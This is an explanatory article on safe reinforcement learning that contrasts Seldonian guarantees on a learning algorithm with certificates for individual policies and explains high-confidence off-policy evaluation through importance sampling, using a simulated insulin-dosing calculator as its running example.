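# Safe reinforcement learning: guarantees on the learning procedure and guarantees on the individual policy

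## What can a safety guarantee for a learned policy be about?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, it receives a numerical reward, and it acts again. The aim is to find a way of acting that earns a large total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward alone may not capture, such as that a robot should not fall or that a new treatment should not do more harm than the one it replaces. A learning algorithm can fail to meet these requirements because it works from a limited and partly random sample of experience. Much of the field's theory consists of guarantees about how often, or how badly, it will fail. Some of these guarantees describe the learning algorithm and others describe the particular way of acting it produced, and the two kinds are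 easy to confuse.

A calculator that sets insulin doses is a convenient example. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and many inject it before each meal. Too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which causes harm over the longer term. UMass' *AI Safety* explains that researchers have wanted calculators that adapt to the individual because the right dose differs from person to person. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) used this problem to test a learning algorithm on simulated patients. They presented the calculator as an illustration and did not propose it for clinical use.

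Their calculator applies a simple formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CF, the correction factor, is the drop in blood glucose expected from one unit of insulin, and CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Suppose a person has 133 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, has a target of 108, and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 2 + 6 = 8 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it is about 9.6 units. For one simulated adult, Thomas and colleagues found that the first pair of settings was close to the best available and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

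### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A *reward* is a number received after each step. In the insulin problem, the action is a dose and the state is a complete description of the patient's body. Nobody can measure all of that, so the calculator uses a glucose reading and an estimate of the meal.

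A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The dosing formula with fixed CF and CR is a policy that puts all its probability on a single dose in each situation. Learning means choosing better values for CF and CR. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the record of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. For the calculator, one trajectory is one day with three meals.

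The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Many problems discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Thomas and colleagues instead averaged a penalty over every minute of the day. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target of 108 mg/dL and is twice as heavy below the target as above it. A reading of 54 gets a penalty of about 1.8, while a reading of 162, which is equally far from the target, gets about 0.9.

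The same policy gives different returns on different days because meals vary in size and timing. Researchers therefore usually define a policy's performance as its *expected return*, the average return over all the trajectories it could generate, weighted by their probability. When Thomas and colleagues plotted 300 simulated days under each of the two settings above, returns varied so much from day to day, compared with the difference between the settings, that a few days of data would not reliably show which setting was better.

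An algorithm that learns by trying doses on a patient would be hard to defend, so much work on safety starts from *logged data*, a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier policy, the *behaviour policy*, has generated. The behaviour policy is often also the *baseline policy*, the one now in use. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the algorithm receives a static collection of trajectories and has to find a policy with high expected return whose expected cost stays under a limit. The log has to contain some variety, because if a patient has only used one pair of settings, it contains no direct evidence about any other pair.

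### Two meanings of "safe"

A new policy is often called safe if it performs no worse than the baseline. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, the requirement is J(new) ≥ J(baseline), sometimes with a small permitted loss. This suits a clinic that has a tolerable treatment and wants to avoid replacing it with a worse one. But a policy can meet the requirement and still have the baseline's faults. If the doctor's settings cause hypoglycaemia twice a week, a calculator that does the same can pass. The requirement also depends on how well the return measures what matters, since a policy can raise the return by cutting the hours of high blood sugar while making low blood sugar somewhat more common.

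The other usage limits harm itself. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) marks certain states as bad and calls a policy safe if its probability of ever reaching one is at most a chosen threshold. Medicine has similar limits. For frail older adults with diabetes, *How to take action beyond ambulatory glucose profile*, a set of Latin American expert recommendations, gives a goal of less than 1% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. Such a limit does not depend on how good the old policy was. However, it ignores benefit, so a calculator that hardly ever recommends insulin might satisfy it and be useless.

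A safety guarantee can limit harm by comparing the new policy with the old one. Thomas and colleagues let the user score each trajectory for harm separately from the return, for instance −1 if something undesirable happened that day and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the negative of the probability of a bad day. Requiring that the new policy's expected score be no lower than the old policy's therefore means that bad days become no more frequent. The user has to recognise a bad day in the record but need not know which settings cause one.

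Another definition, from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), counts a policy as safe if, whenever someone stops it, the system can still get back to its starting point with a set probability. The paper's example is a robot helicopter that must be able to land. The paper also shows why safety has to be a property of policies and not of single states or actions. In one of its examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards. Similarly, a correction dose of insulin may be harmless on its own but dangerous if the policy adds another an hour later.

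### What an average leaves open

Both main definitions usually concern averages over many runs. Neither rules out harm in a particular run, which is easy to forget once a policy is called "safe".

The clinical limit of 1% allows about seven of the 720 hours in a 30-day month to be spent below 70 mg/dL, and those hours could all fall in a single night. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* also separates readings of 54 to 69 mg/dL from readings below 54, which call for prompt carbohydrate, but a single total does not distinguish them.

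The most widely used formal model of safety is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step can incur a cost and the expected total cost must not exceed a limit d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this model and states that its constraint does not keep the cost of every trajectory within d. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the stronger objection that a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Suppose the cost is minutes of severe hypoglycaemia per day and the limit is an average of five. A policy that causes five minutes every day meets the limit, but so does one that causes none on 99 days out of 100 and 500 minutes on the remaining day.

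A chance constraint distinguishes these two calculators because it limits the probability that the cost of a run exceeds some threshold, as in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026). If at most 0.5% of days may have more than an hour of severe hypoglycaemia, the calculator with the 500-minute days fails, because those make up 1% of its days. This constraint better describes what most people would want from the device, but it still limits only how often such days occur, and a policy right at the 0.5% limit would produce nearly two a year.

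A safety guarantee can sometimes rule out harm entirely. When a system's behaviour is well understood and mostly predictable, engineers can prove that no bad state is reachable. Heck and colleagues note that such absolute safety is not attainable in many settings. Learning algorithms face a further difficulty, according to UMass, because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act.

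### From a sample of runs to a bound

Even a guarantee about an average must rely on a finite sample, because nobody observes the average directly. A *confidence bound* turns the sample into a number that lies on the safe side of the unknown average with a stated probability.

The simplest version rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Run a fixed policy n times, independently, and rescale the returns so that each lies between 0 and 1. Let m be the average of the n returns and μ the policy's true expected return. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters the policy by t or more:

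Pr(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Now choose the failure probability one is willing to accept, δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for t. The result is t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ m − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With n = 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the subtraction is about 0.039. If the returns averaged 0.80, the lower bound is 0.761. With 100 runs the subtraction grows to 0.122, and with 10,000 it shrinks to 0.012, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. Increasing the confidence has a much smaller effect, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 at 1,000 runs raises the subtraction only to 0.048.

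The same calculation works for the frequency of harm, with the margin added instead of subtracted, because a probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not. Suppose a calculator runs for 1,000 days without an episode of hypoglycaemia. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the frequency of days with an episode, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 15,000 days without one, or 41 years. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution of outcomes in the range. An exact calculation for yes-or-no events gives about 0.3% from the same 1,000 days. The choice of inequality can therefore determine whether a guarantee is practical, though even the exact calculation cannot establish a very low rate of harm from a small sample.

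The derivation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the range of the returns is known in advance. It assumes the policy was fixed before anyone looked at these data, because the best-looking of a hundred policies may look best through luck. Finally, it assumes the runs come from the policy being evaluated. If the only data are logs from a different policy, the returns need a correction before the inequality applies.

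The 95% refers to variation in the sample, since the true expected return μ is fixed. If someone repeatedly collected 1,000 fresh runs and computed a new bound each time, the bound would be above μ in at most 5% of the repetitions. A safety claim can therefore contain two different probabilities. In "With 95% confidence, hypoglycaemia occurs on at most 2% of days", the 2% concerns days lived under the policy, and the 95% concerns the data behind the claim. Vignola and colleagues make the same distinction. Their cost limit averages over the starting state and the noise within a run, while the high probability in their theorem is over the randomness of learning.

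### Three objects of a guarantee

Whatever "safe" means in a given case, the guarantee has to attach to something, and there are three main candidates:

- **The procedure.** A procedure guarantee limits how often a learning algorithm returns an unsafe policy, counted over all the data sets it might have received.
- **The policy.** A policy certificate is evidence or a proof that one particular, finished policy meets the safety requirement.
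- **The running system.** A guarantee can also cover a policy together with a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions as they come up, whatever policy proposes them.

Suppose a hospital uses one learning algorithm to adjust the calculators of 1,000 patients, each from that patient's own records. If the algorithm returns a harmful policy with probability at most 5%, the hospital should expect no more than 50 patients to get a worse calculator than before. This helps the hospital decide whether to adopt the algorithm. But each patient has only one calculator. Its settings are now fixed, and they either cause more hypoglycaemia than the old ones or they don't. What, if anything, can the patient conclude about that calculator from the 5%?

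## What exactly is promised when the guarantee belongs to the procedure?

The answer to the patient's question depends on what the 5% measures. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues defined the 5% precisely by writing the safety requirement as a condition on the learning algorithm, which the designer must meet before anyone runs the algorithm on real data.

### A constraint on algorithms

Let D be the whole data set that the algorithm receives, for instance one patient's log of several months. An algorithm *a* is a function that turns D into a solution a(D), here a pair of settings for the insulin calculator. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour. If g(θ) ≤ 0, the policy θ behaves acceptably, and if g(θ) > 0, it does not. The designer must ensure that

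Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the user wants bad days to become no more frequent. Then g(θ) is the probability of a bad day under θ minus the probability under the old settings. If 8% of days are bad under the old settings and 6% under the new ones, g is −0.02 and the new settings are acceptable. At 9%, g would be +0.01 and the new settings would be unacceptable.

Only D is random in the formula. If the patient had eaten different meals during those months, the log would have been different, and the algorithm might have chosen other settings and so changed g(a(D)). The value of g for any given pair of settings would have stayed the same. Some algorithms also use random numbers of their own, which the definition treats as part of D.

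The complete formulation is the *Seldonian optimization problem*, which takes its name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Ordinary machine learning looks for a solution θ that maximises some objective f(θ). Here the designer looks for an algorithm:

maximise f(a) over algorithms *a*, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i

Finding the best such algorithm is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call any algorithm *Seldonian* if it satisfies the constraints, regardless of how well it does on f. Each constraint has its own failure probability. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, at least one could fail on up to 10% of data sets, so a user who needs both to hold together has to combine them into a single g.

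Under this arrangement, the user only has to define bad behaviour and choose δ, and the designer does the rest. The more familiar approach is to penalise harm in the reward, and the insulin experiment included an algorithm that did this. Over 200 simulated trials, that algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. With a penalty, gains elsewhere can outweigh harm, and the algorithm can only penalise the harm it estimates from a limited log.

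Later work mostly keeps the same form of guarantee but changes g or the setting. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which concerns agents cooperating with unfamiliar partners, describes extensions to multiple objectives and changing environments. The home page of the *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package for building these algorithms, also lists work on corrupted training data and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees.

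### What would have to be repeated

In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues explain the probability by imagining many repetitions of both data collection and learning. If we drew many data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting solutions should misbehave.

In the hospital with 1,000 patients, each patient's data come from a different source, but the limit of 50 expected failures still holds. A Seldonian algorithm must meet its constraint without knowing the distribution of the data, so each patient's run fails with probability at most 5%, and the expected number of failures is the sum of those probabilities. The actual number of failures can exceed 50. If every run failed independently with probability exactly 5%, this would happen nearly half the time.

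Checking such a promise by experiment takes many data sets, which a simulator can supply. If the insulin algorithm's true failure rate across data sets had been 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 trials would have been about 1 in 28,000. A single patient's log is not enough for this check because it yields only one run of the algorithm.

When a claim contains two probabilities, such as 95% confidence that hypoglycaemia occurs on at most 2% of days, the 2% is part of g and the 95% is 1 − δ. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, uses separate symbols for the two. It guarantees with confidence at least 1 − δ that the returned policy has a probability of at most ε of violating a safety constraint or earning less than a declared minimum. Setting ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.001 would give strong evidence that the policy is moderately safe.

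The constraint applies to algorithms, so it covers a policy only as an algorithm's output. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing solution that another algorithm trained.

### Why not require that this policy is probably safe?

It may seem more natural to put the probability on the policy. Let S be the set of safe policies. One could ask for the θ with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

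Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ

Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected a requirement that an individual policy θ have a high probability of belonging to S, the set of safe policies. A given pair of settings either makes bad days more frequent or does not, so Pr(θ ∈ S) is 1 or 0, and only the policies in S meet the requirement. The problem becomes finding the best safe policy, which nobody can do directly without already knowing which policies are safe.

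A guarantee on the procedure differs from a chance constraint, which limits how often a policy leads to harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2019 paper, distinguishes the probability that a solution causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a solution with a high probability of causing harm. The first probability is a fixed property of the solution and doesn't depend on the data. The user usually doesn't know it, so a constraint on it alone gives the algorithm no way to tell which solutions qualify. The algorithm can, however, use data to keep the second probability small.

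The argument assumes that probability means long-run frequency. Many statisticians also use probability for degrees of belief, and in that sense a patient can be 95% sure that a calculator is safe, even though it already either is or isn't safe.

### Choosing among tested policies

The supplement therefore also considers a constraint on belief. B(θ ∈ S | D) measures how strongly the data D support the claim that θ is safe, and the algorithm chooses the best policy among those with B ≥ 1 − δ.

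Thomas and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the set of permitted policies now depends on the data and is therefore random, whereas a designer's goals presumably are not. This mostly concerns whether the formula expresses what the designer wants. The second is that an algorithm can satisfy the constraint on every data set and still return unsafe policies most of the time, which matters much more in practice.

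Suppose there are 20 candidate pairs of settings, all slightly unsafe and so close to the limit that each has a 5% chance of passing a test at δ = 0.05. The test's guarantee holds for each pair individually, but the algorithm returns a policy whenever at least one pair passes. If the tests were independent, the chance that all 20 pairs fail would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The algorithm would return an unsafe policy on the other 64% of data sets.

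| Slightly unsafe policies tested | Chance that at least one passes, if tests are independent | Largest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% |

The last column is the general limit in the supplement, min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of policies under consideration. It follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The error rate reaches this limit when the errors never coincide, meaning that no data set produces errors in more than one policy's test. If all 20 policies were nearly identical, the same data sets would produce errors in every test, and the error rate would stay near 5%. Tests that share a log usually fall between these extremes. Safe policies among the candidates also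 lower the error rate, since the algorithm may choose one of those instead. But the algorithm can't determine how many candidates are safe, and because CF and CR can take any value in a range, the number of candidates is infinite and the limit is 100%.

One remedy is to make every test stricter. By Boole's inequality, testing each of 20 policies at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 keeps the chance of any error at or below 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000 runs per policy, this raises the safety margin from 0.039 to 0.055. Even for a million policies, the margin would be only 0.092. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses bounds that hold for all candidates at once. In the best-of-N method, a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. The algorithm chooses the N with the strongest lower bound on improvement and returns to N = 1, the existing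 behaviour, if no bound is positive. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of ever larger samples. Seldonian algorithms more commonly set data aside to test a single candidate.

The objection applies to some measures of belief, but not to a Bayesian posterior probability. The examples of B in the 2017 version are likelihoods, which measure how probable the data would be if the policy were safe or unsafe, and the supplement extends the argument to measures built from confidence bounds. With a posterior, if every permitted policy has at least a 95% probability of being safe given D, then so does the one the algorithm picks, because the algorithm uses no information beyond D to pick it. But a posterior requires a prior, a probability distribution over the kinds of patient there might be. The resulting 5% limit on the error rate applies to the average over patients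 drawn from that prior, and the rate for an unusual patient could be much higher. The Seldonian constraint uses no prior and has to hold for each patient.

### Safe algorithms and safe policies in 2015

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already used "safe" for both algorithms and policies. In that paper, the user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and a failure probability δ, and an algorithm is called safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ. The guarantee must hold however the user tunes the algorithm. The algorithm may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with a partly hidden state.

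The 2015 paper calls a *policy* safe if one can ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that its performance is at least ρ₋. This is "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data", not about the policy itself. The same calculator can therefore be safe given one log and not safe given another, though it performs the same in the patient's body in both cases. A policy can also be "safe" and perform below ρ₋ if the log happened to be misleading. The 2019 paper instead defines a safe solution as one with g(θ) ≤ 0, whatever anyone has observed or believes. A reader who applies this definition to "the algorithm returned a safe policy" in the 2015 paper will mistake a statement about the evidence for a statement about how the policy actually performs.

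The 2015 paper also states its aim as choosing, from all the safe policies, the one with the best predicted performance. "Safe" there refers to belief given the data, so the aim has the same form as the belief constraint that the 2019 supplement rejects. The algorithm itself does not have this flaw. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh note that testing just two policies on the same data can double the error rate to 2δ, so they test only one. By 2019, the requirement on the algorithm had become the definition of the problem. The newer formulation is also more general, and the 2015 algorithm is a special case of it in which the only undesirable behaviour is a drop in performance.

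### No Solution Found

Sometimes there is too little data for any algorithm to return a new policy and still meet its guarantee. Seldonian algorithms may then return *No Solution Found* (NSF). The formulation treats NSF as a possible solution and defines g(NSF) ≤ 0, so returning it never counts as a failure.

What happens after the algorithm returns NSF depends on the application. A patient with working settings can keep them. If g compares the new settings with the old ones, keeping the old ones gives g = 0, so NSF satisfies the constraint. With an absolute limit, such as at most 2% bad days, the old settings may themselves violate it, and g(NSF) ≤ 0 is then only a convention. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, for example, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to give helpful answers while keeping the average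 score from a separate model of harmfulness below a threshold. They define g(NSF) as 0 and let the practitioner decide whether to return to the base model, which may not meet the threshold. A newly diagnosed patient is a harder case, because there are no old settings to keep and somebody has to choose a dose. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable where a decision other than NSF is necessary.

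NSF also lets a useless algorithm satisfy the guarantee. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF has a failure probability of zero, so it is Seldonian for every g and every δ. The objective f is supposed to give this algorithm a low score, but the safety constraint does not exclude it. Data sets for which an algorithm returns NSF also count towards the 95%, so δ does not limit the share of *returned* policies that are unsafe.

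A failure rate means little without a record of how often the algorithm returned a solution. The Seldonian Toolkit plots three quantities against the amount of data: how well the returned solutions perform, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often a solution that passed the safety test is unsafe. Measuring the first and third requires knowing each solution's true performance and whether it is safe. People with one real data set usually don't know this, so they approximate it by resampling that data set.

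Results from 2015 show why the separate figures matter. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb a hill. With 50 trajectories and their most cautious bound, the algorithm never changed the initial policy, so its safety record alone would not have distinguished it from an algorithm that always returns NSF. With 900 trajectories it could improve on the initial policy, and with 5,000 it went straight to an optimal one.

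### Exact guarantees and approximate ones

Whether an algorithm counts as "Seldonian" depends on the kind of confidence bound it uses. Because Hoeffding's inequality can require an impractical amount of data, many researchers use Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as if it followed a normal distribution, or the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. These methods usually give tighter bounds that hold only approximately. An algorithm that relies on such reasonable but false assumptions is called *quasi-Seldonian* ("semi-safe" in 2015).

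Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared the methods on a skewed distribution with a known mean, computing 95% lower bounds 100,000 times at each of several sample sizes between 20 and 2,000. Their exact bound, which uses an inequality better suited to skewed data than Hoeffding's, was never wrong, although a 95% bound may be wrong 5% of the time. This extra safety required more data. The t-test erred less than 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% with larger ones, while the bootstrap stayed around 5%. In a similar experiment with a million trials, Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the bootstrap's error rate slightly above the permitted 5%.

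These results are reassuring for that distribution, but an approximation can fail badly when harm is rare. Suppose a calculator causes an episode of hypoglycaemia on 1% of days and someone tests it for 50 days. About 60% of the time, there will be no episodes, so the sample's mean and standard deviation will both be zero, and so will the t-test's 95% upper bound on the frequency of episodes. The bound is therefore wrong about 60% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. With no episodes in 50 days, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 17%, which is correct but not very useful.

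Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to state the false assumptions openly. They also object to relabeling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by restricting it to problems where the assumption holds, when real problems will satisfy it only approximately. Their own insulin algorithm was quasi-Seldonian, and a tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit gives its t-test algorithms the same label. For a tutorial algorithm with δ = 0.1, UMass expects a failure rate below 0.1, or at least around it.

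By this standard, the language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues is also quasi-Seldonian. Their theorem limits the probability of returning an unsafe model to δ, but it assumes normally distributed estimates. They note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the harm scores are bounded. The normal approximation is much less worrying for the average of thousands of harm scores than for a few dozen days with no episodes. Their experiment provides only limited evidence for the guarantee. With δ = 0.1 they saw no failures in 30 trials, which would happen about 4% of the time even if the true failure rate were 10%. They also resampled existing data to make the training sets. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials showed that training produced acceptable models but not whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

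### Comparison with "probably approximately correct" learning

The guarantee resembles an older one from learning theory, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced for classification and Strehl, Li and Littman later adapted to Markov decision processes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible after a specified number of episodes. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. As in the Seldonian constraint, the probability is over the random data the algorithm might have received.

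The two guarantees differ in what they compare the policy with. Suppose the best possible expected return is 0.90, the old settings achieve 0.88, and ε is 0.05. A PAC algorithm may output settings that achieve 0.85 and still satisfy its guarantee, although the patient is worse off than before. It may also output settings that achieve an excellent return but cause more hypoglycaemia, if the return does not fully reflect that harm. A Seldonian algorithm with a suitable g may do either of these things on at most a fraction δ of data sets, but it can output settings whose expected return is far below the best possible.

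A PAC algorithm must also output a near-optimal policy once it has the specified number of episodes, so one that always returned NSF would fail. The required number can be enormous, or known only up to an unstated constant. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh had a similar problem with conservative policy iteration, an earlier method whose theory showed that its policies would improve steadily. The analysis gave only the rate at which the necessary number of trajectories grows with the size of the problem. On a grid of 16 squares, they found that the method needed more trajectories than their whole experiment covered to change the policy even once. A Seldonian algorithm doesn't have to return a policy after a set number of episodes. It can use whatever data it has and return a policy only if a confidence bound computed from those data is good enough.

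## How can a policy's performance be bounded before it is ever run?

A clinic that wants to know how a new insulin calculator will perform before any patient uses it usually has only a log from the old one. Hoeffding's inequality does not directly bound the new calculator's expected return, because the logged returns came from a different policy. *High-confidence off-policy evaluation* uses such a log to compute a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) does this in two steps. It reweights each logged return so that the average estimates the new policy's performance, then computes a confidence bound from the reweighted returns.

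### Reweighting the log

Suppose the old calculator chooses between two pairs of settings each morning, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The return averages 0.70 on days with A and 0.90 on days with B, so the old policy's expected return is 0.74. A proposed policy that has never been run would choose B with probability 0.6. Its expected return is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.82.

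B days would be three times as common under the new policy as in the log, and A days half as common. Multiplying every logged B return by 3 and every A return by 0.5 corrects for this. The average becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.90 = 0.82, which is the right answer. The multipliers are called *importance weights*, and the method is called *importance sampling*.

With several decisions in a row, the weight is the ratio of the whole trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. Write π for the new policy and β for the behaviour policy. The probability of a trajectory τ under π is

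Pr(τ | π) = Pr(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · Pr(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · Pr(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Nobody knows most of these factors, since they describe how the patient's body responds to insulin. But the same factors appear in Pr(τ | β), so they cancel in the ratio:

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β) = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

Only the two policies' action probabilities remain, and the clinic can look those up. Thomas proves that the cancellation also works when the policies depend only on an observation, such as a glucose reading, instead of the full state.

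Multiplying the return R(τ) by this weight gives an unbiased estimate of π's performance from a single logged trajectory:

E[w(τ)R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | β) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ) = J(π)

The sums run over the trajectories that β can generate, so the last step requires that β can generate every trajectory π can. Otherwise, some terms are missing. Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound is still valid when returns lie between 0 and 1, because leaving out non-negative terms can only make the sum smaller. But an estimate of how often harm occurs can be too low, since the missing terms may be the harmful days. A user who wants to limit harm should therefore put a lower bound on the frequency of harmless days.

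### What ten decisions do to the weights

If the new policy doubles the probability of the logged action at each of 10 steps, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A weighted return can then be anywhere from 0 to 1,024 instead of from 0 to 1, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion, from 0.039 to about 40 for 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05. If the weighted returns average 0.8, the lower bound is about −39, which is useless because returns can't be negative. Bringing the margin back to 0.039 would take about a billion trajectories.

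A better inequality would not solve the whole problem. Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at each of ten steps, while the new policy always takes the first. A logged trajectory has weight 1,024 if all ten actions match the new policy's, and weight 0 otherwise. About 38% of logs with 1,000 trajectories contain no match, and those logs give an estimate of zero however good the new policy is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) similarly notes that a moderately large log of uniformly random actions should intuitively contain enough information to evaluate any policy, yet importance sampling still has exponential variance when the policy is deterministic.

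Smaller differences between the policies also compound. If the old policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the variance of the weight is about 21 after 10 steps and about 4.8 million after 50. Researchers call this growth the *curse of horizon*, where the horizon is the number of decisions in a trajectory. For the calculator, doubling the probability of every logged dose gives a weight of 8 after a day of three meals and about 2.1 million after a week of 21.

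### Cutting off the largest returns

Hoeffding's margin depends on the largest possible weighted return, even though values close to it may hardly ever occur. Thomas and colleagues evaluated a new policy for Mountain Car, a control problem involving a car with a weak engine, from 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the log was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

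Their solution is to choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return X with Y = min(X, c). Since Y is never larger than X, E[Y] ≤ E[X] = J(π). Any number below E[Y] is therefore also below J(π). Truncation does bias the estimate, but only downwards, which is the safe direction for a lower bound. The range of Y is now only 0 to c. Applying an inequality by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, which uses the sample variance as well as the range, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

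J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is the average of the truncated returns and s² is their sample variance. The threshold appears directly only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n and not 1/√n. With c = 100 and 100,000 trajectories, that term is about 0.009.

| Method | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound in Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return | −5,831,000 |
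| Maurer and Pontil, without truncation | Largest possible weighted return and the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Spread of the sample, up to the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Truncation | Threshold c and the variance after truncation | 0.154 |

Anderson's 1969 inequality also avoids dependence on the largest possible importance-weighted return, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy. The truncation inequality allows trajectories from several policies.

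If c is too small, truncation removes so much of the return that the bound approaches zero, and if it is too large, the last term dominates again. The best value in Mountain Car was around 100. The threshold c must not depend on the returns it truncates, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose it and compute the bound from the rest. Léon Bottou and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2013 that used the fifth-largest weight in the log as the threshold and set larger weights to zero. Because that threshold comes from the same data as the bound, Thomas classes the method as approximate.

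Truncation helps when the huge weights contribute little to the average, but in the coin-toss example they contribute all of it. With c = 100, the expected truncated return is at most 100/1,024, or about 0.1, so the bound will normally stay below 0.1 even if the new policy's expected return is 0.9.

### Exact bounds, the t-test and the bootstrap

The truncation inequality holds at every sample size for any independent, non-negative weighted returns. Student's t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds but require stronger assumptions. The bootstrap version that Thomas uses, called BCa, resamples the data with replacement 2,000 times, averages each resample, and corrects the resulting distribution for bias and skew.

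The skewed distribution in the error-rate test described earlier was a gamma distribution, whose long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. The truncation inequality was the exact bound that never erred in that test, and the t-test was conservative in small samples. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put the bootstrap's error rate at around 5%, while Thomas's thesis put it just above 5%. This small difference may come from the sample sizes, since the thesis included samples as small as 5 and the paper started at 20.

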